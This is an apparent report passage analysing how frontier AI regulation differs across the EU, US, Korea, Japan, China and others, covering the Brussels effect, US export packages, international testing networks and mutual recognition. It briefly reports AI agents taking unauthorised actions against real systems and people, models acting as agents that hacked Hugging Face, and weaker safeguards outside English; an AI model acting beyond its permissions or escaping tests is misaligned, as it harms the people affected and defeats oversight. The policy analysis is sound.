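Governments are writing different rules for frontier models, but so far the rules have left more gaps than contradictions. Few countries have copied the EU's AI Act, and most rely on voluntary guidance, so developers have binding safety duties for their models in only a handful of places. Repeating similar paperwork for several regulators is fairly cheap for companies. Dangerous models and incidents that no regulator hears about are a bigger worry. Having several regulators does help protect the public when one of them makes a mistake.

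### Duplicated duties, conflicting duties and gaps

Overlapping rules make a company do similar work more than once. A developer that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and sells it widely must tell the AI Office in Brussels, the public in California and the science ministry in Seoul how it manages the model's risks.

Laws conflict when a company can't obey one without breaking another. This would happen if US export law barred a developer from giving foreigners access to a model that the European Commission had demanded to test. No developer has been in that position yet.

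Gaps between jurisdictions can leave a dangerous model under no binding rules. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and offers it only in the US and Japan. The model is below the threshold in the US state laws, the developer can decline the federal review, and Japan's rules are voluntary. The AI Act doesn't apply because nobody offers the model in the EU. Europeans would still be at risk if the model could help someone design a pathogen.

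### The Brussels effect

Rules can converge without a treaty. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's ability to set rules for the world by regulating its own market. A company that adapts a product for Europe often finds it cheapest to sell the same product everywhere.

Bradford gives five conditions for EU rules to spread beyond the EU. The EU must have a large market, the capacity to write and enforce rules, and the will to make them stricter than those elsewhere. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily leave the EU, such as consumers rather than capital. Companies must also find it difficult or expensive to make a separate version of their products for Europe.

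Lawyers call it a de facto Brussels effect when companies choose to follow EU rules outside Europe, and a de jure one when other governments copy the rules. The first can lead to the second, since a company that already follows EU rules may want its home government to impose them on its domestic rivals. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, distinguishes both from a law's extraterritorial reach. OpenAI follows the AI Act for models it sells in Europe because the Act binds it, so its compliance there is not in itself evidence that EU rules are spreading.

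Siegmann and Anderljung wrote *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) when the Act was still a proposal with no separate rules for foundation models. They thought both effects were likely for parts of the law, especially for high-risk products such as medical devices, and that developers might adapt their foundation models so that products built on them would meet EU requirements by default. Nobody can test that prediction yet, because the high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027. In Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, also from 2022, Alex Engler was more sceptical and predicted a "limited" effect.

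### Do the conditions hold for frontier models?

Siegmann and Anderljung reworked Bradford's conditions slightly, and their version fits the model duties that legislators added later.

They expected Europe's large market, served mostly by multinational companies, to keep firms from leaving. That prediction has held up well. In GovAI's data, 89% of the leading US developers' releases reached the EU no later than they reached the US.

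EU rules can change a company's behaviour abroad only where they are stricter than the local ones. They mostly are, though Illinois will require an annual compliance audit that the EU does not. Siegmann and Anderljung considered a "Washington effect" unlikely because the US probably wouldn't pass stricter laws than the EU. They were right about legislation, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's best models worldwide by letter, without any new law.

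The forecast was too optimistic about the EU's regulatory capacity. Diplo's *The gap between AI rules and AI reality* reports that, besides the late standards, many member states failed to name their enforcement authorities on time, and the Commission was late with guidance on which systems count as high-risk. Diplo, which trains diplomats, argues that such failures make it easier for other governments to choose lighter rules.

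Demand must not collapse when compliance raises the price or lowers the quality of a product. This condition probably holds, because complying with the model duties costs little compared with training a frontier model. European customers also can't avoid the rules by switching supplier, since the Act applies to every developer that sells in the EU.

The cost of making separate versions is the most disputed condition. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposing arguments. Christoph (2026) argues that companies applied the GDPR widely because they had rebuilt their data systems for Europe and gained nothing by keeping weaker ones elsewhere. But an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the full documentation. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the safety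 measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, so the Code becomes the worldwide baseline for companies that sign it.

Each argument is right about some of the duties. A developer tests a model for weapons risks once and protects one set of weights, so people in India and Brazil benefit too. But the developer can send a detailed report to the AI Office and nobody else. Companies can also treat Europe separately quite easily, as Meta did when it used a licence to withhold its multimodal Llama models there.

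There is some evidence of a de facto effect, such as xAI's decision to rewrite its safety framework to follow the Code. But Anthropic and OpenAI had similar frameworks before the Code existed, so part of the apparent effect is the EU writing down what the more careful companies already did.

### What other countries adopted

Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU. They looked for rules on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibited uses or capabilities, and incident reporting. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were legally binding. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, six were binding, and most specified a type of test but not what counts as passing. These jurisdictions use similar vocabulary, but most don't require much of the companies that build the models.

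Outside the EU, South Korea has gone furthest in regulating AI. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 (International Trade Administration, *South Korea AI Basic Act*). The safety duties for "high-performance" AI start at 10^26 operations and include managing risks throughout a system's life (Cooley, *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, 2026). A system used in a sensitive field can also fall under separate rules for "high-impact" AI (Stimson Center, *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*).

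Enforcement in South Korea is light. Fines reach only 30 million won, or about €21,000, and the government promised at least a year without investigations or sanctions (Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). Schwab and colleagues count one provision of Korean law as a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, but they also write that no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty. It seems more likely that Korean law doesn't impose one, because outside certification is optional there.

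Japan relies mainly on voluntary guidelines. Under a 2025 law that promotes AI, companies are expected to cooperate with the government, but the law sets no penalties. Under Japanese guidance, developers should assess risks but don't have to share the results with any authority.

**The United Kingdom** has no general AI law. Its AI Security Institute has more experience testing frontier models than most governments, but it tests them by agreement with developers and cannot order a developer to fix a danger it finds. In July 2026, the institute reported 19 cases across ten test runs in which AI agents took unauthorised actions against real systems or people.

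**Brazil** is considering a bill that, like the AI Act, sorts AI systems by risk. The Senate approved it in late 2024, but it had not become law by 30 July 2026. Brazil's existing binding rules cover narrower subjects, such as the courts' use of AI and synthetic material in election campaigns.

**China** regulates AI through separate rules for such things as deepfakes and human-like chatbots. The University of Turku comparison describes compulsory labels on AI-generated content and a filing system for algorithms. Providers of many public chatbots must also pass a security assessment, which gives officials more control before launch than the AI Office has. But the assessment deals largely with what a chatbot may say, and no Chinese rule uses a compute threshold like the EU's.

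Governments have copied the AI Act much less than its supporters hoped. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* gives three reasons: the Act is complicated, the EU adopted it before international discussions had settled much, and companies must pay for compliance before they can sell anything. Norway is an exception, but it belongs to the EU's single market and has to adopt many EU laws anyway.

Siegmann and Anderljung thought China was more likely than the US to copy the EU, although they considered some influence on California plausible. California did pass a law that resembles the Code of Practice, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center thinks the three state laws are moving US regulation towards something comparable to the AI Act. But South Korea and the three states all use the compute threshold from President Biden's revoked order, 10^26 operations, and the EU's lower threshold has not spread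 as widely.

### The American export package

The Trump administration is trying to gain influence by selling technology. The White House's *Executive Order 14320* (2025) sets the goal of having American AI "technologies, standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide.

Groups of companies apply to the Commerce Department with a "full-stack" package, which must include chips and data centres, data systems, models, security measures and applications. The government can support the chosen packages with loans, loan guarantees, political risk insurance and feasibility studies. Trump also told the Secretary of State to help partner countries create "pro innovation" regulation and to look for foreign rules that make American products less competitive. The order doesn't specify any such rules, but officials could easily count the AI Act as one.

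By July 2026, the programme had received 78 applications, three times as many as expected, and officials were worried about a staff shortage (*US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026)). On 16 November, Commerce named the first 33 groups. US diplomats will offer their packages to foreign governments from a "menu", and the companies get faster export reviews (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026)). The "SI" in the programme's new name stands for "super intelligence". Salesforce's package, for example, combines its own cloud service, data software, models and AI agents.

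Unlike the Brussels effect, which depends on companies wanting European customers, this programme depends on foreign demand for American technology. A health ministry that runs on American chips, cloud services and models can't replace them quickly, so its government may hesitate to pass a law that the suppliers dislike. The White House's *AI Action Plan* predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set the global standards".

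The US government can also withhold the technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, because buyers there might divert them. American-owned companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, so an American cloud company can equip a data centre in São Paulo more easily than a Brazilian one. The same month, the US agreed to let Qatar buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

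The export programme is unlikely to spread rules on model safety. A package must include cybersecurity measures, but the order does not require tests of whether a model can help make weapons. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. A government can also buy American technology and still regulate it. The EU itself plans to buy American AI chips on a large scale.

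### Does competition pull standards down or up?

Scholars have argued for decades about what happens when governments with different rules compete for business. In 1974, the legal scholar William Cary argued that Delaware had attracted company registrations by weakening protections for shareholders, and that other states were following it in a race to the bottom. In 1995, the political scientist David Vogel described the opposite, which he called the California effect. California set strict limits on car emissions, and carmakers built cleaner cars to keep selling in such a large market. They then had less reason to oppose the same limits elsewhere, and other states adopted them.

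Whether a company can avoid a rule by moving abroad depends largely on whether the rule covers how a product is made or what is sold. A carmaker can escape a country's limits on factory pollution by moving its factory, but it must still meet limits on pollution from the cars it sells there. The AI Act's model duties work mostly like the car rules, because they apply to anyone who sells in the EU. A developer that moved from Paris to Dubai would still owe the AI Office the same reports if it kept its French customers.

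This is probably why few companies have relocated so far. OpenAI and Anthropic are still based in San Francisco almost a year after California's law took effect, and complying with it is a small burden compared with losing their staff and investors.

Developers can move training and research more easily than sales. In 2025, Getty Images dropped a claim in a London court that Stability AI had infringed copyright by training a model, because Getty lacked evidence that the training had happened in the UK. A developer could similarly test an unreleased hacking model in a country where it doesn't have to report accidents.

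Governments can also weaken their rules before any company leaves. In 2025, CEPA's *The Washington Effect* reported that European leaders were calling for a pause in the AI Act while the US was deregulating. The EU postponed its high-risk rules the next year, but the technical standards supporting those rules were late, so the delay is weak evidence of a race to the bottom.

The record in the US is mixed too. New York weakened its bill to match California's law, while Illinois went further than both. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. OpenAI's single framework for California and the EU fits this prediction. Meta's framework fits less well because it omits one of the risks the Code requires developers to address.

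Overall, the evidence supports Vogel more than Cary on the largest developers' published safety frameworks. There is much less evidence about what those companies would do if a strict rule delayed an important model by six months.

### What fragmentation costs

When a large developer has to duplicate work, the experts' time matters more than the money. Few people can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. If they take a month to repeat a trial because a second regulator wants it in another format, they have a month less to test the next model. A second test is more useful when the testers try something new, as the US government's testers did when they found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

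Different reporting rules can also hide a pattern of misuse. Suppose criminals use the same model to attack a clinic in Brazil, a port in Japan and a water company in Kenya, and each attack causes modest damage. Each government might treat its case as a minor local crime, and the developer might have no duty to tell anyone that the three are connected.

Gomez and colleagues (2026), cited by Schwab and colleagues, found that California's law and the AI Act define reportable harm differently. Gomez and colleagues also found no mechanism to combine related incidents that are each too small to report, and no duty to report near misses. Schwab and colleagues found the same gaps across the 20 jurisdictions they examined, so a company could follow every rule without telling any regulator about such incidents.

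Fragmentation only partly explains these gaps, since a single global law could also omit near misses. But separate systems make the gaps harder to notice.

### The case for more than one set of rules

Different rules let governments learn from one another. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) contrasts the hope that the AI Act will become the global standard with a view of it as one approach among several. In a few years, for example, regulators could check whether Illinois's compliance audits find more problems than the outside model tests under the EU's Code. But they would need to see the results, and the EU's model reports are confidential, while the US government won't publish its framework.

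Having several regulators also protects against a mistake by any one of them. For example, the EU's lower compute threshold very likely covers many recent Claude models that fall below the American one.

Independent testing by several regulators could reduce the chance of missing a serious danger. Suppose three regulators test a model independently, and each has a 20% chance of missing the danger. The chance that all three miss it is 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all used the same flawed test, that chance could be as high as 20%.

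The disadvantage is more false alarms. If each regulator wrongly objects to 5% of safe models, and companies hold back a model whenever any regulator objects, they will hold back about 14% of safe models. An extra regulator also helps less if it doesn't share its findings, because an order to withdraw a model in Europe would not protect Americans.

A single standard might also suit some countries badly. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes critics' concern that European rules don't match the social norms, economies and enforcement capacity of poorer countries. A government with three AI specialists can't supervise developers the way the AI Office does. It might do better to rely on the AI Office's tests and focus on how local hospitals and banks use the models.

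The largest developers would also have more influence over a single standard, since they would need to persuade only one body. They already have a lot of influence over separate standards. For example, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google jointly proposed edits to the White House's draft framework. If a global standard were weak, governments would struggle to fix it quickly. The EU took eight months to amend its AI Act under heavy time pressure, and a worldwide agreement would need the consent of governments that agree on far less than EU members do.

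## Can common standards or international agreements narrow the gap?

Common test methods are the most promising way to narrow the gap, because US and European officials already develop them together and neither side has to change its laws. A shared regulator is much less likely. In September 2026, leaders of more than 20 countries urged governments to explore an international AI institution, and Canada proposed a board to evaluate models. Neither existed by early December, and President Trump rejects international control of AI. Mutual recognition, in which one jurisdiction accepts tests done under another's rules, would need a US law that makes testing mandatory, which Congress has not passed.

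### Who writes the standards?

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. It is responsible for the harmonised standards that support the AI Act's high-risk rules. These standards cover subjects such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

Its worldwide counterpart is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a committee in which national standards bodies from Europe, the US, China and elsewhere vote. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage AI, for example by assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and auditing itself. An outside auditor can certify that a company follows the standard. But the standard doesn't require models to pass any test, so a certified company could still release a dangerous model.

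NIST, the US standards agency, publishes voluntary guidance on AI. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework helps organisations find, measure and manage the risks of their AI systems. A more specific draft, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmark tests of language models. Voluntary standards can still have some legal effect in California, because SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks.

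The European standards ran late partly because the Commission requested them in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, so the committee began work while legislators were still changing the requirements. The committee also could not simply copy the international standards, because they mostly treat risk as a threat to an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act addresses harm to people. For example, hiring software that wrongly rejects disabled applicants might cost its maker very little but still seriously violate the applicants' rights.

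The committee works by consensus among national delegations, and many of its experts are volunteers with other jobs. In November 2025, Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter* that CEN and CENELEC had announced exceptional measures to speed up the work. They gave the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts and allowed standards to skip a final vote if they had already passed an earlier one. This saves months but gives national delegations less chance to object.

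No harmonised standard covers the evaluation of frontier models. The Commission could request one for the AI Act's duties on models, but the high-risk standards were still overdue more than three years after the Commission asked for them. At that pace, a request in January 2027 would produce a standard in 2030 at the earliest.

### How one test could serve two laws

A developer can use the same test under both laws even if the laws are not identical. Larkfield, the imaginary developer from the compliance example, might test whether its model could help someone work with a dangerous pathogen by asking it 200 questions about laboratory problems. With its usual safeguards on, the model refuses 60 questions and answers 105 correctly, or 52.5%. A version without refusals answers 150 correctly, or 75%.

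Two honest laboratories could therefore report very different scores for the same model. A common method would specify which version to test, how to write the prompts, how to grade the answers and how to report uncertainty. With 200 questions, the margin of error on the 75% score is about 6 percentage points either way. If Larkfield's next risk tier begins at 80%, Larkfield can't be confident that the model is below that threshold. With 2,000 questions, the margin would shrink to about 2 points.

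Larkfield could put the result in its model report for the EU's AI Office and summarise it in its California transparency report. The two governments could disagree on whether 75% is too dangerous, as long as they trusted that the figure means the same thing in both places.

Governments have already written part of such a method. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide to automated tests by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), builds on NIST's draft and cites the EU Code's requirement that evaluations be valid and reproducible. Under the guide, evaluators should define what they are measuring, grade every model by the same criteria, and record each change they make to get better answers from a model.

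The guide is a good start, but it leaves out most of the tests that matter for the worst risks, including adversarial testing of safeguards, tests of AI agents, and trials of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. Larkfield could use it for the 200 questions, but not to test whether its model can hack into a bank or escape from a test environment.

### The International Network

The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Its members compare methods and run joint tests, in which several institutes test the same models. The Network does not approve models or enforce any law.

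The members had completed three joint exercises by July 2025:

- **November 2024:** Institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, several languages and its tendency to invent facts. They found that small differences in method could change the results.
- **February 2025:** They tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names Singapore, Japan and the UK as the leaders. Safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English, and human reviewers still had to check the automated grading.
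- **July 2025:** They tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The exercise was mainly about how to test agents, and it showed the value of reading an agent's whole record of actions as well as its final score.

The language exercise illustrates what one country can miss by testing alone. An American laboratory that tests a model only in English would not find that it gives dangerous answers in Swahili, but the Kenyan institute might.

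The US helped to lead the 2024 exercise but does not appear in the published lists of participants for the two 2025 exercises. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute CAISI and added the task of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. That December, the Network also dropped "safety" from its name and narrowed its purpose to measurement and evaluation. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) reports that the UK became the Network's coordinator.

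The United States has stayed involved despite these changes. CAISI hosted the December meeting in San Diego, and NIST (2026) wrote that the consensus there reflected many of CAISI's efforts and that the centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests". The 2026 guide then drew heavily on NIST's draft. The US government seems willing to cooperate on how to measure models as long as the work isn't called regulation, and it has had a lot of influence over the result.

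Members met again in Seoul in 2026 and plan to focus particularly on agents in their next guidance, according to the British AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That would fill the most important gap in the first guide, since the models that hacked Hugging Face were acting as agents.

A bigger obstacle is that CAISI no longer leads all US testing. Under Executive Order 14409, the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models exceed the classified hacking threshold. deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues warn in *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* that this separate process could confuse companies about which agency to work with. It could also confuse foreign governments, because CAISI attends the Network's meetings but the NSA decides whether a model is covered.

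### The Hiroshima code and the Trade and Technology Council

G7 leaders published a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI on 30 October 2023, the same day President Biden signed his order. They had begun the talks under Japan's presidency, so the code is known as the Hiroshima code. It lists 11 actions, including testing models before release, reporting incidents, investing in security and helping people identify AI-generated content.

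The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Companies answer a common questionnaire about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies.

The questionnaire lets a company describe its practices once for readers in many countries. But the OECD does not verify the answers, and a company that ignores the code faces no penalty. The published answers are also much less detailed than the model reports the AI Office receives. The framework is therefore useful mainly as a common list of questions, which governments without their own rules could build on.

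The EU and the US once had their own forum for such work, the Trade and Technology Council, which they created in 2021. In December 2022, the council produced a joint roadmap on AI risk management. Officials then agreed on definitions of dozens of AI terms and planned to work together on standards and ways to measure risk. At the council's sixth meeting, in April 2024, the last before Trump returned to office, they announced a dialogue between the AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute.

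The council was good at work that officials could do without new laws, but it could not make the AI Act and Biden's order compatible or bind the next president. Its shared definitions are still useful, though they did little to prevent the dispute over Anthropic's models in June 2026.

### The diplomacy of 2026

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, in June 2026, the same month the US Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models. They did not settle the question of common rules, and in November the EU was still pursuing a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

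The broadest proposal came from Finland and Norway on 21 September. The text, published as President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

- Companies should develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation.
- Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.
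- UN members should explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states" when models cross capability thresholds.

The leaders ask companies to adopt mandatory testing, but a test is mandatory only if a government requires it. They don't say who would set the thresholds, or what countries would do after the institution called them together. This vagueness probably made the statement easier to sign. The first signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and Australia, and the Commission's president.

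Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported the next day that the US, China, the UK, Japan and India had not signed. By 25 September, 26 countries supported the call, but the US and China still did not, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). Almost all the leading frontier developers are American or Chinese, so an institution that included neither country could study most frontier models only from outside or with the developers' permission.

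Canada has proposed a "technology stability board". Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the board would evaluate models before release and that he had discussed it with G7 and G20 governments (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney has suggested modelling it on the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired.

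The G20 created the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the financial crisis. It brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators, which agree on common policies and review one another's progress. Its decisions are not legally binding, but they work because the members can apply them under their own laws. For example, the board publishes a list of the world's most important banks, and national regulators make those banks hold more capital.

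An AI version would lack that foundation. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, but most of the other governments have no equivalent power. The Financial Stability Board also doesn't test individual banks' products, so Canada's proposal is more ambitious than the body it wants to copy. A board that only compared methods and shared warnings would be closer to the Financial Stability Board and much easier to set up.

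Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested another approach from financial regulation, based on FINRA, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a US-led body that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary. A US-led body might appeal more to Washington, but European governments would have good reason to worry about relying on it after losing access to Anthropic's models in June.

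### Why Washington objects

On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the US rejects any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). The same month, he brought together leading technology executives, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026).

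Trump's position makes some sense from an American point of view. The US has most of the leading developers, so an international institution would mostly restrict American companies, while governments with few such companies would vote on the rules. The institution might also learn American secrets and pass them to rivals. But the US would also benefit from it, because a dangerous Chinese or French model could harm Americans, and Washington now has few ways to inspect one.

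Other governments continued without the US. According to Teige's *Finland's AI Safety Push* (2026), governments, researchers and several large AI companies met in Paris on 9 November and promised to check leading models for dangerous abilities and to warn one another of serious incidents. Three days later, the UK and Norway agreed to share testing practices, in a statement that created no legal rights or obligations (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

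At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted more openness about near misses, which existing laws mostly do not require companies to report. This may be the most useful part of his proposal, because governments could start sharing reports of near misses before they agree on how to regulate models.

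Canada also tried to involve China. Carney and President Xi Jinping met in November and agreed to strengthen cooperation, but the Canadian account included no mechanism or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). On 3 December, Solomon was still calling for a board to be set up quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

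The EU renewed its own push for an agreement after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Brussels hoped a weakened Trump would be more open to one, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global rules with Congress but said it would take time.

Her caution is justified. Congress can fund CAISI, question officials and pass laws that require testing, but the president negotiates with other governments and can veto bills. A formal treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The new Congress could make later cooperation easier, but it can't force Trump to join an institution.

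The UK may have a better opportunity. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's upcoming G20 presidency, according to Stanciuc. The US and China both belong to the G20, and the UK has an experienced testing institute and no general AI law to defend. An agreement that the US and China could both accept would probably be limited to shared tests and warnings.

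### What mutual recognition requires

Mutual recognition would let a company take one test and use the result in two jurisdictions. For frontier models, it would need at least the following:

- Both sides require a test by law.
- They use the same test, or accept that the other's is good enough.
- Each can check that the other's testers are competent and independent.
- They exchange enough detail to understand the results.
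- Each can still act if it thinks the other has made a mistake.

In 1998, the EU and the US signed an agreement that lets each side's laboratories certify some ordinary products under the other's rules. For example, an American laboratory can test a wireless router against EU rules, and European authorities accept its certificate. The agreement removes a second round of testing, but each side keeps its own requirements.

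This worked for telecommunications equipment but not for everything the agreement covered. The part on electrical safety failed because the US workplace safety agency would not accept laboratories it had not assessed itself. The part on inspections of medicine factories stalled for years. The two sides revised it in 2017, and US officials examined how each EU country inspected factories. The officials finished in 2019, more than 20 years after the original agreement.

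Aviation shows how closely EU and US regulators can cooperate. Under an agreement that took effect in 2011, the authority where an aircraft is designed does most of the certification work. The other authority reviews the result and concentrates on new or unusual features. Both authorities can legally ground an aircraft, use similar technical standards and have decades of experience with each other's work.

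Trust between regulators can fail even in aviation. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people, and investigators found serious weaknesses in the American certification of the aircraft. European officials had relied on much of that work. After the crashes they carried out their own review and let the aircraft fly again in January 2021, about two months after the US did, with some extra conditions. Recognizing another regulator's approvals saves work, but it can spread one regulator's mistake to everyone who relies on it, so each side needs the staff and legal power to make its own checks.

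Frontier models fail the first condition because EU law requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, but no US federal law does. If CAISI tested Larkfield's model, the AI Office could probably accept the test as the outside evaluation that the Code normally requires. But there is no US federal testing requirement that Larkfield's European tests could satisfy.

Companies also have a reason to resist the sharing of test results between the US and the EU, because the Commission can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model and CAISI cannot. A company that voluntarily lets US officials test its model might stop if the results went to the Commission. The US and the EU could reduce this problem by letting the company choose when to share a result, but companies would then tend to share the favorable ones.

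Secrecy makes the arrangement harder still. The NSA could tell the AI Office that a model had passed its hacking threshold, but the AI Office could not judge that conclusion without knowing how the NSA had tested the model. The EU and the US have had an agreement on protecting classified information since 2007, so the NSA could in principle share more, but it would be reluctant because its test questions could reveal which weaknesses it knows how to exploit.

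"Selective disclosure" is a reasonable compromise for tests that are sensitive but not classified. The Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends this approach, according to AISI. Evaluators explain a test's purpose and method but withhold details that could help attackers, such as questions about weapons. Another government could then repeat the method with its own secret questions, which would also make it harder for a developer to train its model on the answers.

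### Which options are realistic?

The table ranks the main options from easiest to hardest.

| Option | Congress | White House | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common test methods | Continued funding for CAISI | Let CAISI keep taking part | Accept the methods as good evidence |
| Shared incident warnings | Nothing, if voluntary | Let agencies share unclassified reports | Agree on how to protect company secrets |
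| EU acceptance of US tests | Nothing | Allow CAISI to share results | Publish conditions for accepting them |
| Board without legal powers | Possibly funding | Agree to join | Win member states' support |
| Mutual recognition | Pass a law that requires tests | Negotiate and share test details | Negotiate with member states' approval |
| International institution that verifies compliance | Approve a treaty or pass a law | Reverse Trump's position | Negotiate with member states' and Parliament's approval |

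Will LaRivee, one of the experts in deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues' collection, also considers common benchmarks and coordinated warnings about software flaws more plausible than sweeping safety agreements. Benchmarks and warnings would not stop a dangerous release, but they would give better information to the governments that can act.

The Commission could begin without waiting for the US by stating which parts of the Network's guide it will accept as evidence under the Code and publishing the conditions for using another government's test. Christoph argues that regulators elsewhere could build on the EU's work if its enforcement produces information they can use. To make that possible, the AI Office would have to share more than it does now, because the model reports it receives are confidential.

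The Commission could also work with California. The US Constitution bars states from making treaties, but they often sign looser arrangements with foreign governments. California linked its carbon market with Quebec's, and in 2020 a federal court rejected the Trump administration's challenge to the arrangement. The Commission and California could compare safety frameworks straight away, because California's are public. Sharing confidential incident reports would be harder, because SB 53 provides for sharing them with federal and state bodies but does not mention foreign ones.

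A US federal law requiring evaluations, such as the FRONTIER Act, would do more than another summit to make mutual recognition likely. The EU and US could begin with biological risks, where CAISI can test models without relying on the NSA's classified benchmarks, and add hacking risks once they trust each other more.
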